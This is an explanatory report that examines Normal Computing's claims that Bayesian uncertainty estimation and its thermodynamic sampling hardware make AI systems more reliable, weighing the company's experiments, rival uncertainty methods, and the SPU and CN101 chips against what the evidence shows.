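# Normal Computing's claims that probabilistic AI makes AI systems more reliable

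## What Normal Computing claims, and the ideas the claims rest on

Normal Computing is a New York company that makes software for designing computer chips and is developing chips that calculate with random electrical noise. Faris Sbahi, its chief executive, founded it in 2022 with Antonio Martinez and Yui-Hong "Matthias" Tan, according to the company profile in AI Engineer's *AI for semiconductor design and thermodynamic computing*. The founding team came from Google Brain (an AI research group), Google X (a laboratory for experimental projects) and the data-analysis company Palantir. The company raised $8.5 million in a seed round (early start-up investment) in June 2023. Sbahi, Martinez and Tan reported in *Normal Computing Corp* (2025) that its seed capital had reached $35 million by March 2025. Samsung's investment fund, Samsung Catalyst, led a further $50 million round in March 2026,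 and Normal Computing (2026) put the total raised at more than $85 million.

AI systems make mistakes without signalling them. For roughly its first two years, the company mainly argued that people could rely on these systems more if the systems computed how uncertain they were. It called this approach probabilistic AI, a name that covers Bayesian inference (updating probabilities as evidence comes in), uncertainty quantification (methods that attach a measure of uncertainty to a model's output) and sampling (drawing many random values from a probability distribution to learn its shape). These methods take a great deal of computing, and the company proposed to do it more efficiently with hardware that uses physical noise to sample.

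### Hallucination, overconfidence and calibration

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A hallucination is a fluent statement by such a model that is false or unsupported, though definitions vary. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package for detecting hallucinations, counts any "false or misleading content". OATML, a University of Oxford research group, complained in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that the word has "expanded to include almost every kind of being wrong", and saw no reason to expect one mechanism behind all these errors. A company can therefore claim progress on "hallucinations" with a method that stops one sort of error but may do nothing about another.

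Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, observed that language models tend to phrase falsehoods as confidently as truths, so anyone using them for high-stakes work has to verify everything. Researchers can also extract from a model the probability it assigns to its answer being right. A model is overconfident when these probabilities are higher than the rate at which its answers are actually right, and calibrated when the two match.

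Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gives 80% confidence to every answer. If 80 answers are right, the system is calibrated. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Lowering every score to 60% would fix the calibration, but the scores still wouldn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. Another system might also get 60 answers right, but give 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. This system is also calibrated, and it is far more useful because someone who checks only the 50 low-confidence answers will find 35 of the 40 errors. Better scores make errors easier to find, but the number of wrong answers falls only when a person or other software acts on the scores.

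### Bayes' rule and averaging over many models

An ordinary neural network ends its training with one fixed value for each of its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The data seldom single out one setting, however. Many settings may fit them almost equally well and then give different answers to a new question. Bayesian methods keep all the settings in play and weight them by plausibility. With θ for a setting of the parameters and D for the training data, Bayes' rule is:

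p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The prior, p(θ), is how plausible the setting was before the data arrived. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the data if that setting were true. Dividing by p(D) makes the probabilities add up to one. The result, p(θ | D), is the posterior, the probability distribution over the model's parameters given the data. A Bayesian system then predicts by averaging the predictions of the different settings, each weighted by its posterior probability.

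A toy case with two settings, A and B, shows how averaging can lower confidence. Suppose each has a prior of 0.5, and the training data has a likelihood of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B. The posterior is then 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. On a new question, A gives the answer "yes" a probability of 98% and B gives it 30%. Training that keeps only the best-fitting setting yields A's 98%, while the weighted average is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 81%. If B had given 97%, the average would have stayed at about 98%. Averaging therefore lowers confidence where plausible settings disagree and leaves it nearly unchanged where they agree. It doesn't help when A and B have learned the same falsehood from the data, because they then agree on the wrong answer and the average remains confident in it.

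Duffield (2024) made essentially this argument in *posteriors*, the company's introduction to its software library for these methods, writing that one can "average predictions over many plausible model instances". Duffield also acknowledged that nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network with billions or trillions of parameters, so practitioners approximate it. The traditional approach, Markov chain Monte Carlo, represents the posterior by a long series of random samples, and its standard form has to go through the whole dataset at each step. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025) still described Bayesian learning with modern models as theoretically compelling but "computationally challenging", which is the problem the company's hardware plans start from.

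### The public claims, 2023 to 2025

Normal Computing made its hardware argument early, and energy efficiency was part of it from the start. In a blog post accompanying its early 2023 preprint *Thermodynamic AI*, the company wrote that there was "general consensus" on the benefits of Bayesian methods for reliability, but that they had remained niche because they fit poorly with digital hardware. A digital computer uses energy to suppress noise, then has to do more work to imitate noise in software. Hardware that fluctuates naturally could supply the randomness directly. The company presented this as a route to "fast, massively energy-efficient, and reliable AI".

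When Normal Computing's seed round closed in June 2023, its public message focused on AI mistakes. Clarke's *Ex-Google engineers' probabilistic, AI startup raises seed funding* listed unpredictable factual errors, or hallucinations, among the limitations hindering professional and enterprise use. Sbahi gave an example in AlleyWatch's *Normal Computing Raises $8.5M for its Generative AI Development Platform*. A financial adviser asks a language model what to recommend to a client who is saving for a child's college education, and the model makes up details or supplies outdated ones. Sbahi said that with probabilistic AI, models "can detect when they synthesize inaccurately" and can correct themselves by querying a database again or turning to a person, but offered no measurements to support this.

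Celesta Capital, which took part in the round, made a slightly stronger claim than Sbahi. Its *Creating Reliable and Transparent AI* (2023) called hallucinations "unacceptable for mission-critical applications" and said that Normal Computing's method makes models "more reliable and less likely to make inaccurate predictions". Celesta thus claimed that models would make fewer errors to begin with, whereas Sbahi had described catching errors and then acting on them. Celesta's managing partner, Nicholas Brathwaite, said in a remark that Clarke quoted that AI must be "able to comprehend the limits of its own reasoning".

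Two months later, according to its dated list of posts, the company published "Eliminating hallucinations (fast!) in Large Language Models with Finite State Machines". The method forces a model's output to match a regular expression, a formal pattern of permitted characters, and does not involve uncertainty. It can guarantee that a date is in the right format, but the date may still be wrong. In October 2023 the company returned to detecting errors and announced a "novel supervised hallucination detection method" in *Explainable Language Models*.

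Normal Computing made its best-known claim in a January 2024 press release, which reported an experiment in which the company's prototype computer, the stochastic processing unit (SPU), made a neural network's outputs more reliable and easier to control. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes the SPU as a circuit board with eight noisy cells. The unsigned text of the release said that such work "could one day help eliminate hallucinations" and lead to agents that are "controllable and safe". Sbahi, quoted in the release, was more guarded and called the experiment "one important step" in a bet on AI agents reliable enough for institutions to trust. Patrick Coles, the chief scientist, spoke of capability and efficiency and did not mention hallucinations. The company also wrote that probabilistic methods "may be thousands of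 times more efficient" on a thermodynamic computer, its term for a machine that computes by letting a noisy physical system settle and reading samples from it. The company did not claim that anyone had reduced hallucinations in a language model, but it did invite readers to connect an eight-cell circuit board with that result.

In April 2024 Duffield wrote that spending more computation on uncertainty could produce language models that "hallucinate less, understand their own limits, and even reason with higher precision". Later in the same post, Duffield wrote more cautiously that "in principle" one might hope a measure of uncertainty would predict hallucinations. That October, Sbahi told the investor Celesta Capital, in its *NextGen Tech* (2024), that Normal Computing's systems "regularly outperform on accuracy, quality, and calibration versus the generalist models". Sbahi named no model,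 gave no figures, and credited the advantage to specialising in particular industries rather than to Bayesian inference. By 2025 Normal Computing was promising on a product page that two AI assistants, Adam and Eve, "know what they don't know" and so can tell when to go ahead and "when to defer" to a person.

These statements run together three claims that can succeed or fail separately:

- Uncertainty estimates reveal errors. For this to hold, a language model's answers must be wrong more often where the computed uncertainty is high, on questions whose true answers the testers know.
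- Noise-based hardware makes the estimates affordable. This is a claim about cost, and a chip could bear it out by drawing cheap samples from a posterior that is useless for finding errors.
- Systems that compute their uncertainty act more reliably. Here the estimate has to change what happens next, for instance by sending a doubtful case to an engineer who then catches the mistake.

The January 2024 sentence about hallucinations depends on all of them, because producing samples efficiently helps only if the samples expose the errors and somebody acts on those errors.

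### From reliability to energy

The subject changed gradually. In the October 2024 interview with Celesta Capital, Sbahi still opened with hallucinations, but said that the company was now concentrating on semiconductors. He was already using the phrase "AI energy crisis". Five months later Sbahi and colleagues recast the whole company around chips and planned to sell design software first and thermodynamic hardware from 2027. In August 2025 the company announced that it had sent the design of its first thermodynamic chip, CN101, for manufacture. In the announcement, Sbahi talked about the limits that "today's energy budgets" place on AI.

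By the time of the $50 million round, Normal Computing's new account of its purpose was complete. Sbahi told Fortune that the company's mission was to tackle the "so-called AI energy crisis" (Goldman, 2026, *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst*). In a release the same day, the company wrote that it "was founded to tackle two converging crises", the complexity of chip design and the energy needs of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the answer Sbahi gave in June 2023, when AlleyWatch asked what had inspired the company. He talked about the gap between impressive models and the demands of real use, where information is incomplete and noisy, and did not mention energy or the difficulty of designing chips. The explanation of the company's name also changed. In 2024 Sbahi told Celesta Capital that "Normal" referred to the normal distribution of probability theory, as a tribute to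 the company's probabilistic models, and to a no-nonsense culture. In 2026 Goldman reported that it referred to a "more normal way of computing", in which software matches the physics of the hardware.

The fullest recent statement of the company's aims is *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (Coles, 2026), published in August. Coles describes the goal as "the world's best AI inference engine", meaning hardware that runs trained models cheaply, and writes that "from the beginning, the target was diffusion models", the models behind most image generators. The early 2023 post did discuss diffusion models at length, which partly supports this claim, but it also emphasized Bayesian methods and reliability, and Coles's account omits that emphasis. The role of noise has also changed. In the reliability argument, random fluctuation lets a machine explore many plausible models and so measure its uncertainty.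 Coles values noise mostly because generative models already use randomness and "tolerate randomness and lack of precision", so a chip can stop using energy to suppress it. A chip could meet all these newer aims without helping users tell which answers are false.

Outside organizations now describe the work in the same terms. In *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), ARIA, the British research funder that supports the chip, described the project as a search for radically more efficient computers. Quanta Magazine, in a July 2026 survey of the field, gave low power consumption and low heat as the attraction.

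Normal Computing has not withdrawn the reliability claim, but it no longer gives it prominence. In November 2026 its home page advertises a planned 10- to 100-fold gain in AI inference per dollar and per watt, along with faster checking of chip designs, and does not mention hallucination, calibration or uncertainty. The company's promises of correctness are now about chips. Its 2026 profile for the trade show DAC offers hardware engineering "with zero defects", and Normal Computing's *Normal EDA*, the page for its chip-design software, bases that promise on human review, links from each test back to the specification, and autoformalization, which uses a language model to turn ordinary text into statements in a formal language that software can check. The older idea survives mainly as research. Normal Computing's *Research* still lists uncertainty quantification and the posteriors library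 among the company's interests, and Coles includes Bayesian neural networks "that quantify the uncertainty in their predictions" among the workloads the hardware might one day run.

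## How Bayesian methods estimate a language model's uncertainty, and what the tests show

Normal Computing's main contribution to estimating uncertainty is posteriors, a free software library it released in April 2024. Duffield and colleagues presented the accompanying paper in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The library works with PyTorch, a widely used neural-network toolkit, so users can apply it to a downloaded language model such as Meta's Llama. It offers several ways to approximate the posterior.

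### Approximating the posterior

The simplest method is the Laplace approximation, which starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. It measures how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the parameters move away from their trained values. It then treats the posterior as a bell curve centred on those values. The curve is narrow where the fit worsens quickly, because few other values are plausible, and wide where it worsens slowly.

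A full version also has to record how each parameter varies with every other. For the 218 million parameters that Duffield and colleagues tuned in their main language-model experiment, this would take a table of about 48 quadrillion numbers. Users of large models therefore simplify further, for example by storing one width per parameter and ignoring how the parameters vary together.

Variational inference usually produces a bell curve too, but it learns the centre and the widths together, adjusting them to bring the curve as close as possible to the true posterior. A network's posterior can have several separate peaks, each representing a quite different group of settings that fit the data well, but the single bell curve from either method describes one peak at best.

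Stochastic-gradient sampling assumes no particular shape. Ordinary training looks at a small batch of data and nudges the parameters in the direction that improves the fit, over and over. The sampling method does the same and adds a small random kick to each step. In its simplest form, one step is:

new θ = θ + ε × g + √(2εT) × z

In this rule, ε is the step size, g is the direction of improvement (the slope of the log posterior, divided by the number of training examples N), z is drawn at random from a normal distribution, and T is a "temperature" that sets the strength of the noise. When T is zero, the last term vanishes and the rule becomes ordinary training. When T is 1/N, the noise keeps changing the parameters, and if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, their values are in the long run samples from the posterior. The company hopes to get this noise from physical processes instead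 of software.

With a large dataset, 1/N is tiny, so the kicks are too. Duffield and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary ensemble (several copies trained from different random starts, with no added noise) therefore already approximates the posterior "in some sense", and that memory limits the number of samples. Someone working with a large network can store only a few, while statisticians working on small problems typically draw many thousands.

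### Measuring disagreement between copies

For language models the company relied mostly on an ensemble with noise added. It works as follows:

1. Train several copies of the model on the same data, each with its own random kicks and its own shuffling of the data.
2. Keep the final parameters of each copy as one sample from the posterior.
3. Feed a new text to every copy and average the probabilities they give to each possible next word.
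4. Compute how uncertain the averaged prediction is, and how much of that uncertainty comes from disagreement between the copies.

The last step uses entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how widely a prediction spreads its probability. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two words has an entropy of 1 bit. The formula is:

total uncertainty = H(average of the copies' predictions)

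aleatoric uncertainty = average of H(each copy's prediction)

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be quite sure the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from little data.

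Suppose two copies choose between two possible next words. One gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is an even split, so total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each copy has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so aleatoric uncertainty is 0.47 bits and epistemic uncertainty is the remaining 0.53. If both copies instead give each word 0.5, total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric. An ordinary network provides only the total, which is the same in both cases. Like averaging, though, the formula misses errors that the copies share, so epistemic uncertainty is 0 if both give 0.9 to the same wrong word.

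### The company's own experiments

Duffield and colleagues tested the ensemble on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They froze everything except the last attention layer and trained ten copies of that layer on science textbooks. ChatGPT generated 100 true scientific statements, which the researchers checked by hand. They then removed the last word of each statement and had the model predict it. They repeated the test in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks, to see whether uncertainty would rise.

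They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen English one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. They also measured the loss on the English statements, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the true next word.

| Model | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, epistemic uncertainty | Loss on English (lower is better) |
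|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| Ordinary tuning | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| Samples along a single chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

The ensemble separated the two languages best, and its epistemic uncertainty separated them better than its total uncertainty did. But it predicted the English words slightly worse than the ordinarily tuned model. The single chain, which takes all its samples from one training run, had an AUROC of 0.17. This is far worse than guessing and means that its epistemic uncertainty was usually lower on the Samoan text than on the English. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain never left one peak of the posterior, so its samples were nearly identical and gave similar predictions even on text the model could not handle.

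The experiment lacks an important control, an ensemble of ten ordinarily trained copies. Without it, the improvement could come mostly from using ten copies rather than from the Bayesian noise. In a similar, earlier example from Duffield's blog post, models trained on English restaurant reviews also showed higher epistemic uncertainty on Spanish ones.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the quality of the approximation matters. Duffield and colleagues trained a network of 2.7 million parameters to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset. Variational inference and sampling predicted held-out reviews considerably better than ordinary training, while a plain Laplace approximation did badly. The bell-curve methods also improved markedly when the researchers sharpened the posterior, which shouldn't help if the approximation is good. Sampling improved only slightly,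 and the parallel ensemble got worse as the researchers reduced its noise towards zero, so the noise seemed to help here. In another test, on Llama 2, a Laplace approximation helped the model retain earlier books while it trained on later ones, which has little to do with detecting errors.

None of these experiments measured whether uncertainty reveals false statements. All 100 science statements were true, and the researchers scored the ensemble on recognizing Samoan, which ordinary language-identification software can do. They did not report whether epistemic uncertainty was higher when the model completed an English statement wrongly. The hope in Duffield's blog post, that epistemic uncertainty could predict hallucinations, therefore remained untested. *Uncertainty quantification with PyTorch*, an ICLR poster by Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, used the Samoan test again but called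 epistemic uncertainty "a better indicator of hallucinations". They reasoned that harmless variety, such as a choice between synonyms, counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

### From unfamiliar text to wrong answers

An independent comparison from August 2026, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, comes close to the missing test. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin tuned five copies of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on question-answering datasets. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original network unchanged. They added no noise to their ensemble, but they computed total and epistemic uncertainty with the same formula as Normal Computing. They then measured how well each score identified the questions that the model got wrong and, separately, the inputs that they had corrupted, for example by replacing the passage containing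 the answer with an unrelated one.

| Dataset | Wrong answers, total | Wrong answers, epistemic | Corrupted inputs, total | Corrupted inputs, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.806 | 0.723 | 0.830 | 0.854 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.847 | 0.787 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.693 | 0.699 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.766 | 0.767 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.834 | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.702 |

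The epistemic score did better on corrupted inputs in four of the five datasets, sometimes only slightly, which fits the company's Samoan result. It did worse on wrong answers in all five. The gap was widest on the first three datasets, where the model writes its answers freely and the poster's argument about synonyms should apply most. The score probably did worse on wrong answers because a model can make mistakes through ambiguity as well as ignorance, so subtracting the aleatoric part removes useful warning signs.

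The ensemble's total uncertainty still did fairly well, beating the entropy of a single untuned model on four datasets by 0.02 to 0.08. Some of that gain may come from the tuning rather than the ensemble. Laplace approximations around one tuned copy did about as well as the five-copy ensemble. Manchingal and colleagues' own method, which rates an answer by the lowest probability that any copy gives it, had the best score overall, reaching 0.833 on TriviaQA without the passage. So disagreement between copies does carry information about errors, but the company's formula may not be the best way to use it.

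### Cheaper rivals

The best-known alternative is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024. It needs only one model, with no retraining and no posterior over the parameters. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. If ten answers all mean Paris, the entropy is 0, however differently the model words them. If five mean Paris and five mean Lyon, the entropy is 1 bit.

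Semantic entropy was influential, but it no longer looks like the leading method. In the comparison by Manchingal and colleagues, it scored 0.71 to 0.81 on the three free-answer datasets. The plain entropy of the same model's first answer word scored higher on all three, by margins that ranged from slight to clear. On the multiple-choice datasets, semantic entropy performed about as well as guessing.

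In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on five models. When the models had to answer directly, without writing out their reasoning, two methods that score how far repeated answers agree did best overall. The probability of the whole answer, which takes very little compute to calculate, came next. All 16 methods in that part of the study were kinds that need less compute. None was a Bayesian ensemble, so the ranking doesn't show how one would have done. Even the two best methods were unreliable. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, one of them had an AUROC of 0.70 on trivia questions, 0.55 on programming problems and 0.46 on school mathematics, which is no better than chance.

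### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

Some researchers doubt that anyone can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in the way the formula suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. By the formula above, the learner's epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit, the maximum. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, and by that definition it is almost zero, because only two are left. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments on image classifiers in which epistemic and aleatoric scores had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 and detected unfamiliar inputs about equally well.

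Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the formula only estimates what people want to know, which is how much a model's uncertainty would fall if it could learn from unlimited further data. The formula measures how much the models that are plausible given current data disagree, and this can be a badly wrong estimate. They accept that the score helps researchers choose which data to collect next, but propose starting instead from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong.

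The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even less clear in conversation. If a user asks an ambiguous question, the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but the system can remove it by asking what the user meant. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the distinction and builds a calibration method on it, but acknowledges that measuring additional features of a case can reduce its aleatoric uncertainty.

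The dispute matters less to Normal Computing than it might seem, because a score that finds errors is useful whatever it is called. The Gemma results show that the total and epistemic scores can behave quite differently in a language model, but they also undercut the company's reason for wanting to separate them. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer cares about the chance that it is wrong, and the source of the doubt may be irrelevant, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* observed in 2019. The source matters more to a developer deciding whether to collect more data.

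### Confident errors and the habit of guessing

Every method described so far fails when a model is wrong but its measured uncertainty is low. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases among questions that a model could consistently answer correctly. They changed the prompts slightly, for instance by adding an introduction in the voice of a child working on a school project, and collected the resulting wrong answers. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, for a wider set of prompts.

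These figures cover only errors on questions the model can normally answer, so they leave out falsehoods it has learned firmly from its training data. On the other hand, Simhi and colleagues measured one model at a time. The members of a Bayesian ensemble might disagree about some of these errors, but Simhi and colleagues did not test one.

The opposite problem occurs when a model shows clear signs of doubt but answers anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Repeated sampling would have easily exposed this error. Kalai and colleagues argue that the model's training and testing encourage such guessing.

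Their argument has two parts. During initial training, a model learns to imitate text, including facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later, developers tune and compare models on tests that award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores an average of 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would score −0.4 on average, so "I don't know" would score higher.

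The first part gives the Bayesian approach some support, because copies of a model may well disagree about a fact that rarely appears in the data. The second points to a much simpler remedy, which requires no posterior and no new hardware. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how its main tests score answers. The two remedies can work together, since a model that is allowed to decline a question still needs some estimate of when it should.

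### What Bayesian methods cost

Researchers who favour Bayesian methods acknowledge their difficulties. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that the field's focus on accuracy has led it to neglect uncertainty, continual learning and scientific data, where Bayesian deep learning has advantages, but they concede that it still faces obstacles. In *Bayesian deep learning*, a lecture given in August 2026 at the Technical University of Denmark, Hauberg said that Laplace approximations "worked okayish" on small networks but fail on larger ones, and that other Bayesian approximations follow the same pattern. The usual workaround is to treat only part of the network as uncertain, most often the last layer, with results that Hauberg called "hit-or-miss". Normal Computing's Llama 3 experiment and the tests on Gemma both used workarounds of this kind, which mostly worked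 on Gemma.

The workaround saves a lot of memory, because ten copies of Llama 3's last attention layer have about 2.2 billion parameters in total, whereas ten copies of the whole model would have 80 billion. But the ensemble can capture uncertainty only about what that one layer has learned, and the copies share any mistakes in the frozen layers.

Ou and colleagues class most Bayesian and ensemble methods among those that need the most computation, because they involve extra training or several models. Nearly all of them also require access to the model's parameters, which customers don't have if they can use the model only through its maker's service. Anyone who can query the model can instead estimate its uncertainty by asking it the same question several times.

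Better algorithms have already reduced the extra training time. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that training takes about 3 times as long as ordinary tuning for a three-member ensemble, 4.19 times as long for an older variational method, and 1.23 times as long for its own method, which needs almost no extra memory. For each uncertainty estimate, its method still has to draw several samples of the parameters and run the model with each, so most of the remaining extra computation happens when the model answers questions rather than during training.

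## How noise-based hardware draws the samples, and what the prototypes show

Normal Computing first tried sampling with noise on the SPU, which Melanson and colleagues described in a 2023 preprint and a 2025 Nature Communications paper. The board samples only from Gaussian distributions, which are bell curves extended to several variables. A Gaussian is completely determined by its average and its covariance matrix, a table that records how widely each variable varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

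### From a matrix to a set of voltages

Each of the SPU's eight cells contains an inductor and a capacitor, so its voltage oscillates when a current disturbs it. Twenty-eight switchable links, one for every pair of cells, let the cells influence each other. Inverting a matrix A takes four steps:

1. A digital computer translates A into capacitances. The links supply the entries off the diagonal, and each diagonal entry is the capacitance of one cell plus that of its links.
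2. A control chip feeds a random current into every cell.
3. The circuit runs until it reaches equilibrium, when the voltages still fluctuate but their starting values no longer matter.
4. A converter reads the voltages up to 12 million times a second, and the digital computer calculates their covariance, which is the inverse of A.

The inverse appears because, at equilibrium, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. The capacitors store an energy of ½VᵀAV, where V is the list of voltages. In units that absorb the noise strength, the probability of V is therefore proportional to exp(−½VᵀAV), which is a Gaussian with covariance A⁻¹. Anyone who wants random samples rather than the inverse can use the voltages directly.

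Take two cells with one unit of capacitance each, joined by a link of one unit. Each diagonal entry is 1 + 1, and the link contributes −1 off the diagonal:

A = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]

A⁻¹ = [[0.67, 0.33], [0.33, 0.67]]

Each voltage should therefore have a variance of 0.67. Their covariance should be 0.33, which is positive because the link pulls the two voltages together. A finite number of readings gives only an estimate of these values. With 100 independent readings, the estimated variance will typically be off by about 0.09. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of readings, so with 10,000 readings it will typically be about 0.009. Readings taken in quick succession are nearly identical, so they add less information than independent ones.

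Melanson and colleagues generated the SPU's noise artificially, on a digital chip, using a circuit whose output follows a fixed sequence that only looks random. Natural thermal noise was too weak to affect the SPU's circuit, according to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 survey, *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow*.

### What the board did

Melanson and colleagues inverted an 8×8 matrix on three copies of the board, taking 12,000 readings on each. The error fell similarly on all three as readings accumulated, but never reached zero. The researchers attributed the remaining error to imperfections such as capacitors that differ slightly from their stated values. More readings can't remove errors from such imperfections, because they make the circuit invert a slightly different matrix.

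They then used the board for Gaussian process regression, which fits a curve with error bars to data points. The method has to invert a matrix with one row per data point, so the board could handle eight points. The researchers took these from a sine curve and added noise. The SPU inverted the matrix, and a digital computer did everything else. The fitted curve was only "starting to look somewhat sinusoidal", though the true curve lay mostly within the error bars.

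The last experiment is the basis for the company's January 2024 claim that the SPU had made a neural network more reliable. The researchers trained the network on "two moons", a standard toy dataset in which points on a plane form two interlocking crescents, to tell one crescent from the other. The network's final layer was a Gaussian process, which makes its predictions less certain for points far from the training data. To map that uncertainty, the researchers needed Gaussian samples at 64 grid points. The SPU has only eight cells, so they split the grid into patches of eight points and sampled each patch separately.

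They judged the result by comparing the SPU's map of uncertainty with one from a digital computer running the same method, and reported "relatively good agreement". The best the SPU could do on this benchmark was match the digital computer, so the network would have been just as reliable without it. The hardware offers speed and lower energy use, and any gain in reliability has to come from the method it runs. Faster sampling could still help indirectly if it let people use a method that is too slow on ordinary computers, but the two-moons problem is easy for an ordinary computer. The test was also about recognizing unfamiliar inputs, and a score that does this well may be less good at finding wrong answers.

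### How large a gain the company predicted

The SPU did not outperform a digital computer at anything. Melanson and colleagues modelled a much larger version and compared it with a real graphics processor (GPU), an Nvidia A6000, on drawing 10,000 Gaussian samples. The GPU used Cholesky sampling, a standard method whose workload grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. The researchers expected the SPU's workload to grow only with the square. In the model, the SPU overtakes the GPU in speed at about 3,000 dimensions, and at 10,000 dimensions it is roughly ten times faster and uses about a tenth of the energy.

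Normal Computing cited this paper for its January 2024 claim about gains of "thousands of times". The paper's model does not predict such a gain for any size the researchers examined. If the advantage keeps growing in proportion to the number of dimensions, as the scaling implies, it would reach a thousandfold at about a million dimensions. The model also assumes that every cell links to every other, which would require about 50 million links for 10,000 cells and about 500 billion for a million.

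The model also generously assumes that the components have 16 bits of precision, or about 65,000 distinct levels, while each cell on the real board offers four capacitances and each link three settings. The researchers wrote that "true evidence" of an advantage would come only from larger hardware.

Quanta Magazine noted that generating the artificial noise used energy, which is one reason the prototype doesn't demonstrate the promised energy savings. Coles replied that the advantage comes from the computation itself, which runs "for free" once noise drives it.

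Later work that Coles co-wrote shows that even this part has a price. Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, still described better energy efficiency as something that people have "hypothesized". They derived a lower limit on the energy that a thermodynamic computation must waste. In units where the thermal energy and the circuit's relaxation rate both equal 1, it is:

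energy wasted × total time × (1 − quality) ≥ distance²

Quality is the share of the total time spent sampling rather than setting up the problem. Distance is how far the circuit's probability distribution must move from its starting state to the answer. Halving the set-up time therefore doubles the minimum waste.

Thermodynamic algorithms typically switch the circuit abruptly to the new problem and let it settle, which wastes more energy than necessary. For the 2×2 matrix above, starting from two unconnected cells, the formulas of Rolandi and colleagues give a waste of 0.45 units for an abrupt switch, however long the circuit then settles. A perfectly planned change lasting ten relaxation times would waste 0.018 units. Planning it perfectly requires knowing the answer in advance, but in simulations of slow changes, a steady ramp wasted about twice the minimum or less.

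In practice, reading out the answer takes far more energy. At room temperature, 0.45 units is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Melanson and colleagues assumed in their model of the enlarged SPU that each cell uses 0.005 milliwatts, mostly for the converter that reads its voltage 10 million times a second. That is 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per reading, over 100 million times as much. Rolandi and colleagues leave this energy out because in their theory measuring the circuit takes no work. Coles's "free" computation is therefore a very small part of the total energy use, and the savings will depend mainly on the electronics around it.

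### The move to a digital chip

Normal Computing addressed the SPU's limited precision and scale by making the next design largely digital. Belateche (2025), who leads the company's chip engineering, explained the change in *Scaling Thermodynamic Compute*, acknowledging that the board could sample only from Gaussians and that stray electrical effects and mismatched components cause trouble for many all-analog designs as they grow. In CN101, the company's first chip, each variable is a 32-bit number in a digital register rather than a voltage on a capacitor. Programmable units let the chip handle non-Gaussian distributions. It has four tiles with 64 variables each, enough for 256-dimensional problems.

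Data moves on and off CN101 slowly, and Belateche called it a test chip. The plan for its successor was to put control circuits and memory on the chip, so that it could sample from one distribution after another without waiting for outside data, which would reduce the readout problem. The 32-bit registers remove the SPU's coarse settings but not sampling error. They also complicate the company's original argument for saving energy, because a digital register has to suppress noise to hold its value.

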